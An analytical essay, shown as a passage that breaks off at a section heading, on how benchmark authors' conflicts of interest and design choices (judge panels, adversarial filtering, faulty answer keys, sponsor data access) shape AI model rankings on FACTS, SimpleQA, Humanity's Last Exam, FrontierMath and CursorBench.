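In December 2025 Google expanded FACTS into a suite of four benchmarks. Grounding kept its original items. Parametric consists of trivia questions that models answer from memory, Search allows them to use the web, and Multimodal asks about images. The overall FACTS score is the average of the four. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, ranked 15 models, of which these were the top six:

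| Model | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search | FACTS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 46.1% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 46.9% | 63.2% | 63.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 44.1% | 55.8% | 77.7% | 61.8% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 25.7% | 58.6% | 75.3% | 53.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 39.9% | 57.1% | 74.8% | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 39.2% | 30.6% | 73.2% | 51.3% |

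Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 by 7 points overall, and almost three-quarters of that lead came from Parametric, a memory test that makes up a quarter of the score. On Grounding, the original test, it was slightly behind GPT-5. Without Parametric, Gemini 3 Pro would still have come first, but by only 2.5 points, so the decision to include the test at that weight greatly widened its lead.

Google also weakened the Grounding panel by cutting it from three judges to two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, so averaging leaves half of one judge's bias instead of a third. Anthropic no longer has a model on the panel, and xAI, which makes Grok, has none either. Cheng and colleagues chose the judges by comparing candidates' ratings of 320 answers with human ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did poorly, but it was more than a year old, and the published results include no newer Claude model.

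Parametric and Search both use a Gemini model as the only judge. This is less worrying than it would be on HealthBench, because the judge compares a short answer with a reference answer, which leaves little room for subjective judgment. For Parametric, Cheng and colleagues also tried a mixed panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, and the ranking stayed the same.

Some of Google's other choices disadvantaged its own models or treated competitors equally. Every model in the Search benchmark uses the same search engine, Brave, which Google does not own. The team also removed many Search questions that earlier Gemini models could answer. For Parametric, it removed questions that any of five freely downloadable models got right, so that the filter would not single out the commercial models in the ranking. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the provisional answers for that filter, although three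 human annotators then checked each question and answer.

The headline score on Search and Parametric still favours guessing over declining to answer, because it is the percentage of all questions that a model answers correctly. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that guessing is the best strategy under this rule. On Parametric, Gemini 3 Pro declined 1.4% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 31.3%.

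If scores count only the questions each model attempted, Gemini 3 Pro falls from first place to fourth on Search, behind three Claude models. However, a model could do well under that rule by answering only the easiest questions. Under the rule from the Alder example, where each wrong answer loses a point, Gemini 3 Pro would still lead Search, with 72.0 to GPT-5's 64.5. Its first place is fairly robust, but the size of its lead over the more cautious models depends on the scoring rule.

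The Multimodal ranking also depends on how "factuality" is defined. An answer passes only if it includes the essential facts and contradicts nothing in the image, the rubric or common knowledge. Gemini models included more of the essential facts, while OpenAI's GPT-5 models made fewer contradictory claims. Gemini 3 Pro avoided contradictions in 57.3% of its answers, compared with 64.7% for GPT-5. A rule that penalized only contradictions would have ranked GPT-5 above Gemini 3 Pro. Google's combined rule puts two Gemini models first, although their lead over GPT-5 is within the margin of error.

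### Why Google's models might lead

Google's results may have an innocent explanation. A developer that works hard on a skill needs to measure its progress, so it will probably write a test of that skill and also do well on it. The launch results fit this explanation, since the judges from OpenAI and Anthropic also rated Gemini's answers higher.

Honest tests can still be misleading when taken together. If each company publishes benchmarks for the skills it has worked on most, each will tend to lead on its own, and skills that no company has made a priority will get less attention. Mixed judges and private questions can't correct this, because the bias comes from the choice of subject. It is also hard to tell whether a company tested a skill because it had worked on it or because it expected its own model to win. It would help to check whether Gemini leads by as much on outsiders' tests of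 the same skills.

Google has not kept its lead on every part of FACTS. In late March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Search with 85.6% and Parametric with 78.9%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). A few days later, The Aggregate Digest reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro led Multimodal but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was first on Grounding with 76.2%. Google and OpenAI each supply one of the two Grounding judges, so any bias toward a judge's own developer's models should at least partly cancel out. Google has since published Humanity's First Exam, another test on which a competitor came first, as Rojas reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (2026).

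## SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam: choosing questions by which models fail them

Adversarial filtering starts with a pool of questions and an answer key. The benchmark author runs one or more models on each question and keeps only the questions that enough models get wrong. People usually review the remaining questions. The author then tests a wider group of models on them, often including the models used for filtering. In a common variant, a person writes a question, immediately sees how the models answer, and must revise or replace it if they do too well.

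Benchmark developers use models to filter out easy questions, which no longer separate the best models. By early 2025 the leading models scored over 90% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of academic subjects. But the choice of models used for filtering can affect the ranking. Cheng and colleagues tried to limit this effect in FACTS, whereas OpenAI's SimpleQA and the independent Humanity's Last Exam both ranked models that they had used for filtering.

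### SimpleQA

In 2024, OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains that question writers saw four answers from OpenAI models and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. All four answers came from versions of GPT-4 for most of the work, but towards the end OpenAI replaced one of the models with GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier. A second person then answered each question independently, and OpenAI dropped it if the two people disagreed.

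This filter is mild because a question could be kept even if three of the four answers were right. Wei and colleagues don't list the GPT-4 versions, but they write that they made the questions hard for GPT-4o, so the table lists GPT-4o as a filter model.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | In the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | No |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | Yes |
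| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | No |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | No |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | Not stated |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | No |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | No |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | No |

OpenAI's models took the first two places on SimpleQA, a test built from the mistakes of OpenAI's own models. The scoring rule helped them because Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer about a third of the questions. If each wrong answer loses a point, Claude scores −7.2, close to o1-preview's −5.4 and far above GPT-4o's −22.6.

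Wei and colleagues treated Claude's low scores as a "sanity check" that the questions were hard for all models, not just GPT-4o. The scores support that, but they can't show whether the filter lowered GPT-4o's scores more than Claude's without a comparison with the unfiltered questions.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam comes from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, attracted by co-authorship and a $500,000 prize pool.

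The filter was much stricter than OpenAI's. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, tested every question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions also on o1-mini and o1-preview. Exact-answer questions passed only if every model got them wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Human review reduced these to 3,000 for the launch in January 2025, and the public set now has 2,500.

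The table gives the launch scores and the revised scores from the current version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). An asterisk marks models tested only on the questions without images.

| Model | At launch | Revised | In the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high)* | – | 13.4% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1* | 9.4% | 8.5% | No |
| o1 | 9.1% | 8.0% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.2% | 6.6% | No |
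| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.0% | 4.6% | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3% | 4.1% | Yes |
| Grok 2 | 3.8% | 3.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.3% | 2.7% | Yes |

Neither organiser sold any of these models, but the filter still affected the models unequally. On the questions without images, DeepSeek-R1 beat o1 at launch by 9.4% to 8.9%. o1 had already failed almost every question, while DeepSeek-R1 had not been used in the filter. The filter could easily account for a gap of half a point. However, Grok 2 was also outside the filter and finished behind three of the models in it, so the filter did not push all of its models to the bottom.

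Although the questions were screened for ones that o1 failed, it still scored above zero. The screening allowed it to get some multiple-choice questions right. Models' answers also vary from one run to the next, so o1 sometimes found an answer that it had missed before.

### A worked example

Suppose models A and B each solve 500 of 1,000 candidate questions, and A does equally well on the questions B solves and the ones B fails. The author keeps the 500 questions that A failed and runs both models again. B still solves half of them, but A's new score depends on why it failed them the first time.

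If A lacks the knowledge, it fails all 500 again. If it has an even chance on every question, its first failures were bad luck and it now solves half. For a case in between, suppose A always solves 250 of the original questions, always fails another 250, and has an even chance on the remaining 500. The filter then keeps the 250 that A always fails and about 250 of the even-chance questions. On the second run, A solves about 125 of the even-chance questions, or 25% of the test.

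| A's failures | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0% | 50% |
| Half stable, half chance | 25% | 50% |
| All chance | 50% | 50% |

Two equally good models can therefore get the same score or scores 50 points apart. The gap is smaller if both tend to fail the same questions. For example, if B could solve only 150 of the 500 questions that A always fails, B would score 30% and A would score 0%.

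Now suppose that A's failures are stable and its developer releases a successor, A2. The new model solves 400 of the questions that A solved and 100 that A failed, so its total on the original 1,000 is still 500. On the filtered test, however, the developer can truthfully report a rise from 0% to 20%.

If A2 solves 600 questions, 450 that A solved and 150 that A failed, its real gain of 10 points looks like a gain of 30 on the filtered test. A2 still trails B there, with 30% to B's 50%, even though A2 is now the better model. A company that filters against its own model therefore lowers that model's score at launch, but its next model may appear to improve by more than it has.

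The two effects are hard to separate in Humanity's Last Exam. On questions without images, OpenAI's newer o3-mini scored 13.4%, compared with 7.8% for o1. Some of that gain could come from o1 having been one of the models used to filter the questions. But o3-mini scored much higher than o1 in mathematics (18.6% vs. 7.4%) and physics (15.3% vs. 6.9%), and lower in the humanities and chemistry. The filter should have lowered o1's scores in every subject, so much of the gain in mathematics and physics is probably real.

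### How large the penalty is

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proved that when a model helps filter the questions, its vote can never raise its score if the benchmark's author scores the same answers used for filtering. The vote matters only when the other models' votes leave a question on the borderline, and the question then stays only if the model failed it.

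Li then measured the penalty using stored results from BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. He assembled random panels of models and kept the tasks that fewer than half of a panel solved. Counting a model's own results in this selection lowered its score by about 4 points on a panel of eight models and about 0.4 points on a panel of 96.

The penalty was smaller when the panel voted with its answers to one version of the prompts and Li scored its answers to another, so that the scored answers had not been used for filtering. With eight models, the penalty was 1.2 points, about a third as large. Only some of the failures therefore persisted across versions of the prompts, as in the middle row of the example.

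Filtering can also lower the scores of models related to the filter models. Li compared eight-model panels in which half the models came from one family, such as Qwen, with more mixed panels. Models from that family that weren't on the panel scored 0.66 points lower when the concentrated panel was used. The effect is small, but it could separate two models with nearly equal scores.

MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, filtered its questions with eight models, four of them from Meta's Llama 2 line. Li compared how 154 models did on the original questions and on those that MMLU-Pro kept. The order clearly reversed in 36 pairs of models, and in every pair the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama 2. However, people also reviewed the questions after the filtering, and the published data don't separate the two steps.

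In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four existing benchmarks against each of 18 models in turn. On one benchmark, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Guessing would give about a third. The order of the models also changed with the choice of filter model. When all the scores are very low, a few lucky answers can change the ranking. Phan and colleagues similarly warn that small changes in near-zero scores on Humanity's Last Exam are weak evidence of progress.

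### Wrong answers in the key

Adversarial filtering also favors questions with wrong answer keys. A model that answers such a question correctly appears to fail, so the filter keeps the question. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong answer keys and that the filter model solves 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, which raises the share of faulty questions from 5% to 21%.

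Wrong answers were a particular danger for Humanity's Last Exam, because the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify a solution if it would take more than five minutes. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

The organisers' own audits gave lower figures. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, experts disagreed with the official answer on an estimated 15.4% of the public questions, and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. Disagreement doesn't always mean the answer is wrong. In several cases one reviewer knew of a decisive fact, such as a result in a decades-old paper, that the others had missed.

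Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, then produced its own corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The effect on scores is smaller than these numbers suggest, because some repairs changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer.

Alibaba had a conflict of interest because it decided which answers were right on a test that its own model takes. The results show no sign that it favoured Qwen. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first before and after the corrections, rising from 40.4% to 48.2% on questions without images. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, less than GPT-5.2 (10.0) or DeepSeek-V3.2 (11.5).

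The corrections did change the ranking on the questions whose wording or answer Alibaba had changed, where GPT-5.2 rose from third place (14.4%) to first (52.5%). Whoever corrects a test can therefore affect how models rank on it almost as much as the person who wrote it.

Selective review gave Alder its lead in the lease example. It can also undo the penalty that a filter puts on the developer's own model. In the middle case of the worked example, A fails 375 of the 500 questions on the second run. Suppose its developer reviews only those 375 and discards 80 as flawed, including 40 that B had solved. A's score rises from 25% to almost 30%, while B's stays at 50%.

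### Google's revision of SimpleQA

Google revised OpenAI's test in 2025. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the 4,326 questions to 1,000.

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Same source page as another question | 1,231 | 3,095 |
| Too similar to another question | 431 | 2,664 |
| Source website restricts AI companies' use of its pages | 809 | 1,855 |
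| Too many questions of the same type or topic | 637 | 1,218 |
| Ambiguous question or conflicting sources | 145 | 1,073 |
| Too easy | 73 | 1,000 |

SimpleQA was very repetitive in places, with 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Despite the name of SimpleQA Verified, only 145 of its 3,326 removals were for doubts about the question or its answer.

Google also applied its own filter, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When choosing between similar questions, it preferred those that all three models had failed, and at the end it dropped questions that all three had solved. This may help explain why so many of the later questions had problems. OpenAI had estimated an error rate of about 3% for the original test, but Google removed 12% of the questions it checked for conflicting sources. The two checks used different standards, so the filter may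 explain only part of the difference.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the revised test, with 55.6 to GPT-5's 52.3 and o3's 51.9. The score combines the share of all questions that a model answers correctly with the share of its attempted answers that are correct. Google's changes did not create Gemini's lead, because Gemini had also led on the original questions. Its lead over GPT-5 fell from 4.6 points to 3.3 after the revision. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, graded both versions.

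The largest losses only partly fit the idea of a filter penalty. GPT-4o, one of the filter models, lost 3.5 points. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which came out soon after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another filter model, lost 4.0 and 4.4. All three losses were statistically significant. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, the successor to the third filter model, lost only 1.4 points, which could be chance.

Haas and colleagues also report Gemini 2.5 Pro's score after each step of the revision, but give no such figures for competitors. The score ranged from 54.0 to 58.4. It rose most when Google removed or corrected non-numerical questions with conflicting sources (2.1 points) and when Google began to accept approximate answers to some numerical questions (1.9 points). A developer that tracks its own model's score while revising a test could stop when the score is highest. Google went on to remove the easy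 questions, which lowered Gemini's score by 2.8 points.

### Questions written by models

Some authors now have a model write the questions, which tends to help that model instead of hurting it. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied this in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of several languages with little online text, including Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated every text into English.

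The researchers compared each model's rank on its own test with its average rank on the other two models' tests. To isolate the effect of writing the texts, they first had a separate translation-scoring program grade the translations. On average, Claude ranked 0.09 places higher on its own texts, Gemini 0.12 and GPT-4.1 0.24. When each model also graded the translations, the advantages grew to 0.55, 0.26 and 0.29 places, and every model ranked itself first overall.

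For Claude, most of the bias came from judging, while for GPT-4.1 most of it came from writing the texts. The increase from adding the judge was statistically significant for all three models. The effect of writing alone was smaller, and the evidence for it is weaker.

One cause of the bias was that the models wrote repetitive text in languages they handled poorly. About 22% of Gemini's texts contained heavy repetition, and Gemini translated its own repetitive texts better than the other models did. Choosing more varied texts reduced the bias, but more for some models than for others.

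The problem got worse when a model also had to supply an answer key, in this case a reference translation for each text, because it then wrote texts that were easier for it to translate. A benchmark author that uses its own model to write both questions and answers may therefore end up with a test that avoids the model's weaknesses, whereas an adversarial filter selects questions that the model fails.

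*Silencer* (2025) also found that models do better on average on tests they have written themselves, in both of the tasks it studied. SemVerBench, the test of software version rules, found no such pattern, though its small samples could have hidden a modest advantage. The subject may also matter, because a question about version rules has a definite answer whatever its style, while a model's habits of phrasing can affect how well it translates a text. Xu and colleagues chose languages in which the models differ widely, because all three translate common languages so well that any bias is hard to measure. Their results may therefore overstate the problem for an ordinary English-language benchmark.

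### Scale AI's founder moves to Meta

An author's interests can also change after the test is finished. Humanity's Last Exam lists Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, as one of its three senior authors. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, and Wang left to lead Meta's AI work. Critics pointed out this connection in July 2026, when Meta reported benchmark scores for its model Muse Spark 1.1.

The critics are right that there is a conflict of interest, because Meta competes with the other developers on the exam and owns almost half of one of the two organisations behind it. The affiliations printed in January 2025 do not show this stake.

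But the connection doesn't show that the exam favours Meta. The organisers chose the launch questions months before Wang moved. They used no Meta model in the filter, so Meta's models of that time were not put at a disadvantage, but the models that now compete with Muse Spark were not in the filter either. Some of those are successors to filter models and might still be at a slight disadvantage. In Li's experiment the effect on related models was under one point, and any effect on the exam has probably faded over several generations of models.

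Access to the private questions is a more serious concern. The organisers hold back a set of questions to check for contamination, and this check fails if someone who has seen the questions passes them to a developer. Wang's move makes such a leak easier to imagine, but it is not evidence of one. Other developers also have links to the exam. Phan and colleagues list contributors from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the current version adds one from Meta. Each of these contributors knows the answers to at least their own questions.

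Testers with no ties to Meta or Scale AI could compare Muse Spark's scores on the public and private questions. But as with FACTS, equal scores would not rule out that the developer had seen both sets. This is one reason for the proposals to have outside parties hold the private questions.

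## FrontierMath: a test paid for by OpenAI and run by Epoch AI

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred difficult mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished. Epoch AI, the nonprofit research group that also re-ran GPQA, runs the benchmark and sells no AI models. But OpenAI paid for the problems, owns most of them and can read most of the solutions. OpenAI's competitors can see only the twelve problems that Epoch has made public.

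A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest can take weeks. Every problem has a definite answer, often a whole number or a formula. The model can run Python code while it works, and it submits its answer as a short program. A correct answer earns one point and any other earns zero, so grading doesn't depend on a rubric or a judge model. The conflict of interest comes from OpenAI's funding and its access to the problems.

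### The commission and the late disclosure

*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which Epoch published in January 2025, describes its arrangement with OpenAI. After the investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot, Epoch approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI would own them, as is usual for commissioned work, and would receive the solutions to all but a small held-out set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

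Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor. Epoch asked before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, and OpenAI agreed in time for its 20 December announcement of the o3 model, which featured a record score on the test. Epoch then disclosed the funding but did not say who owned the problems or who could read them.

In January one of Epoch's contractors complained on the discussion forum LessWrong, in a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that most contractors had expected the problems and answers to stay fully private, with only Epoch running the test. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. They had signed agreements to keep their problems secret, and many did not know that an AI developer could read them. Epoch admits that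 its contract allowed it to tell them an AI company was paying. Mathematicians who were not told had no chance to refuse to work for an AI developer.

Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. He also revealed that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems (Fortune, 2025). Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI kept this promise, and as he described it, it covered only training. A developer can also gain from a test by using it to measure progress, for example by releasing whichever version of a model scores highest. An OpenAI researcher said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3.

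Epoch's statements about the held-out set were inconsistent. Besiroglu called it "unseen-by-OpenAI", but Epoch's fuller statement said the set was still unfinished and OpenAI would receive its 50 problems without the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer complained about the inconsistency, pointing out that Elliot Glazer, who led the project at Epoch, had recently promised a test on problems OpenAI had not seen before. The difference between withholding the problems and withholding only the solutions matters because a company that has the problems can hire mathematicians to solve them.

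Epoch promised to disclose industry funding and data access publicly, and to tell future contributors about both before they started work. It also kept the right to publish results that OpenAI might not like, and soon used that right. *The Benchmark Trap* therefore goes too far when it argues that deals like this one invalidate the very idea of AI evaluation.

### Two scores for o3

OpenAI had announced a score of 25.2% for o3, against a previous best of 2.0%. Glazer said Epoch could not vouch for the figure until it had tested the model itself. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had just released, and it scored about 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

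Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said at the December launch that the high score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did a lot of computation before answering. The released model used less computing power. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch adds that OpenAI may have used a better harness. OpenAI had also used an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

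The change of problems can't explain the whole drop. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means o3 solved about 45. If the larger set included all 180, and o3 had solved the same 45 and none of the new ones, it would still have scored about 16%. The rest of the drop must come mainly from the model version, the harness and the computing power.

Epoch's own settings also limited the models. In November 2025 it raised the limit on text per problem tenfold because models were increasingly reaching it. Epoch argues that a standard harness is usually enough to compare models, but that measuring the most a model can do takes more specialised tools. Both scores can therefore have been reported honestly, although customers who used o3 in April got the model that scored 10%.

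If anything, the gap is weak evidence that OpenAI did not train on the problems, because a model that had memorised the answers would not need much computation to repeat them.

### How large a gap must be to stand out

A more direct check is to compare a model's score on the held-out problems with its score on the rest, as with the private and public items in FACTS, but the two scores will differ somewhat by chance.

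The standard error measures the typical size of that chance variation:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here *p* is the share of problems the model can be expected to solve and *n* is the number of problems. Suppose OpenAI has the solutions to 240 problems, Epoch holds out another 50, and a model that gained no advantage from those solutions can be expected to solve half of each set. The standard error of its score is 7.1 percentage points on the held-out problems and 3.2 on the others. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is √(7.1² + 3.2²), or 7.8 points. A gap is conventionally treated as statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error, which here is about 15 points.

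| Expected score | Standard error, 50 held-out problems | Standard error, 240 other problems | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2 points | 1.9 points | 9 points |
| 25% | 6.1 points | 2.8 points | 13 points |
| 50% | 7.1 points | 3.2 points | 15 points |
| 80% | 5.7 points | 2.6 points | 12 points |

The check is close to useless for a weak model. A model that scores 10% on the 290 problems solves 29, and the split would look suspicious only if about 28 of those were among the 240 and one was among the 50.

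The check can miss even a large unfair advantage. If training on the solutions gave a model that scores 50% a true advantage of 15 points, the measured gap would pass the threshold only about half the time. The advantage would have to be about 22 points for the check to detect it four times out of five. An advantage of 10 points would usually go undetected, yet it would add about 8 points to the overall score.

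A difference of eight points on FrontierMath is more than enough to change a ranking. When OpenAI promoted GPT-5.2 as a tool for scientists, it advertised a record 40.3% on the benchmark's main set. Epoch had measured Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 38%, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch had counted ten of the 290 problems as wrong for Gemini because of repeated connection errors, which probably lowered its score by about a point.

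A larger held-out set would help, but only to a limited extent. Splitting the 290 problems evenly would lower the threshold for a 50% model from 15 points to about 11.5. If OpenAI still had 240 problems, the threshold would be about 6 points even with unlimited held-out problems, because chance also affects the score on the 240.

### OpenAI's scores on the two parts

The original problems make up Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. OpenAI later paid for Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI has all 290 of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions, and Epoch withholds the other 20.

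That post and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* give separate scores for the two parts:

| Model | Tiers | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. Training on the solutions would produce a gap in that direction, but a model that had not trained on them would still show a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in six by chance. Epoch rightly says the difference is not statistically significant, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate advantage.

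On Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed the same pattern. Epoch reported in *FrontierMath Tier 4* that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, and that OpenAI had never seen five of them. Epoch found no evidence of over-fitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's result. Over-fitting would mean that the model had learned the particular problems instead of the mathematics.

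That conclusion is fair, but GPT-5.2 Pro's gap is oddly large. If the two parts were equally hard, a gap that large in either direction would turn up only about 3% of the time. The 20 held-out problems may be easier, which could hide an advantage on the other 28. The three models' results also aren't independent confirmations, because all three were tested on the same problems.

Testing competitors' models on both parts could settle this, since their developers have seen neither. If Google's models also score about 32 points higher on the held-out problems, those problems are easier and OpenAI's access probably made little difference. If Google's models score 50 points higher on them, OpenAI's models are doing suspiciously well on the problems OpenAI can read. In these posts, Epoch reports separate scores for the two parts only for OpenAI's models.

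Some advantages would not show up in any such comparison. A company with hundreds of real examples knows which subjects and styles of problem to expect and can commission thousands of similar ones for training, while competitors have only the public examples to work from. The company's model would then improve equally on both parts.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

While testing GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One was in the grading software, so Epoch regraded earlier answers. The other was in the wording, so Epoch corrected it and re-ran every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Only OpenAI models gained from these changes, and GPT-5.2 Pro got credit for both problems, worth about 4 percentage points on the 48-problem test.

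In the lease example, Alder gained an advantage by reviewing only the questions its own model had failed. Epoch avoided most of that bias by giving the strongest competing models the same second chance. But a tester is still more likely to notice a fault when looking closely at a new model's answers, and here the new model belonged to the sponsor, OpenAI.

The benchmark had many more faults than these two. In May 2026 Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later it released a second version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350.

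Secrecy probably helped the errors go unnoticed. Anyone can look for mistakes in a public benchmark, and outsiders found many in Humanity's Last Exam. Only OpenAI, Epoch and the mathematicians Epoch hired could examine most of FrontierMath. If a competitor's model gave a correct answer that was marked wrong, the competitor had no way to find out.

OpenAI may also have paid for the corrections. Epoch's *Funders* page lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" for OpenAI in 2026, which is probably this review. There is no published evidence that the changes favoured OpenAI's models, and Epoch has kept the first version's page online.

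The faulty answers could help detect training on the solutions. If an OpenAI model kept giving the old key's wrong answers while competitors' models got those problems right, it might have memorised the key. One match would prove little, since a model could independently make the same mistake as the problem's author. A dozen matches on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, and none on the held-out problems, would be hard to explain without such training.

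### Newer problems and Epoch's present rules

When Epoch tested GPT-5 Pro, AI models had solved only nine of the 48 private Tier 4 problems at least once. By the time it tested GPT-5.4, they had solved 20. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in the corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site. This count includes every problem that any model has solved, so a single model may still miss some in a single run. But as scores approach 100%, a developer gains less from having seen the solutions.

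Epoch had already begun to use problems that were unsolved when it chose them. The charity Schmidt Sciences funded the pilot of *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, and Epoch alone owns the full version, which launched in July 2026. Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed solution works, instead of an answer key that could leak.

Epoch sells access to the verifiers to help cover its costs. Any company can buy access, but only OpenAI had done so at launch, according to *About FrontierMath*. A buyer can privately check as many attempts as it likes, and could use the verifiers to train a model. Buying access still gives a company an advantage, but its competitors can buy the same access, which they could not do with the original problems.

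*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes another new test, which uses no private verifiers. It consists of 68 unsolved problems from a public website, and a model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in the proof-checking language Lean. The five AI systems tested each had a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra again came first, scoring 3% while the others scored zero, but its lead of two problems is too small to show that it is better.

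Epoch now gets most of its money from grants and donations, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. It also lists work with Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, so OpenAI is not the only developer with a financial connection to the organisation that tests its models. When xAI paid for an evaluation of its Grok 4 model in 2025, Epoch published a poor score of 2% on Tier 4, although connection errors had affected eight of the 48 problems.

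Epoch says it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before taking on a partner, and it has committed to disclosing industry sponsorship and data access agreements. It also discloses that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. If Epoch had followed these disclosure rules in 2024, the mathematicians would have known who was paying and who could read their work. The rules don't change the original deal, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the corrected FrontierMath.

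## CursorBench: a coding test run by a seller of coding models

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, sells its own coding models. It also writes CursorBench's tasks, runs the tests and publishes the ranking. By contrast, a group that sells no models ran FrontierMath, although OpenAI paid for it.

A programmer using Cursor describes a change, and a model searches the code, edits files and runs commands. Customers can choose models from Anthropic, Google and other developers, or Cursor's own model, Composer. In August 2026 SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor.

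### Tasks from Cursor's own engineers

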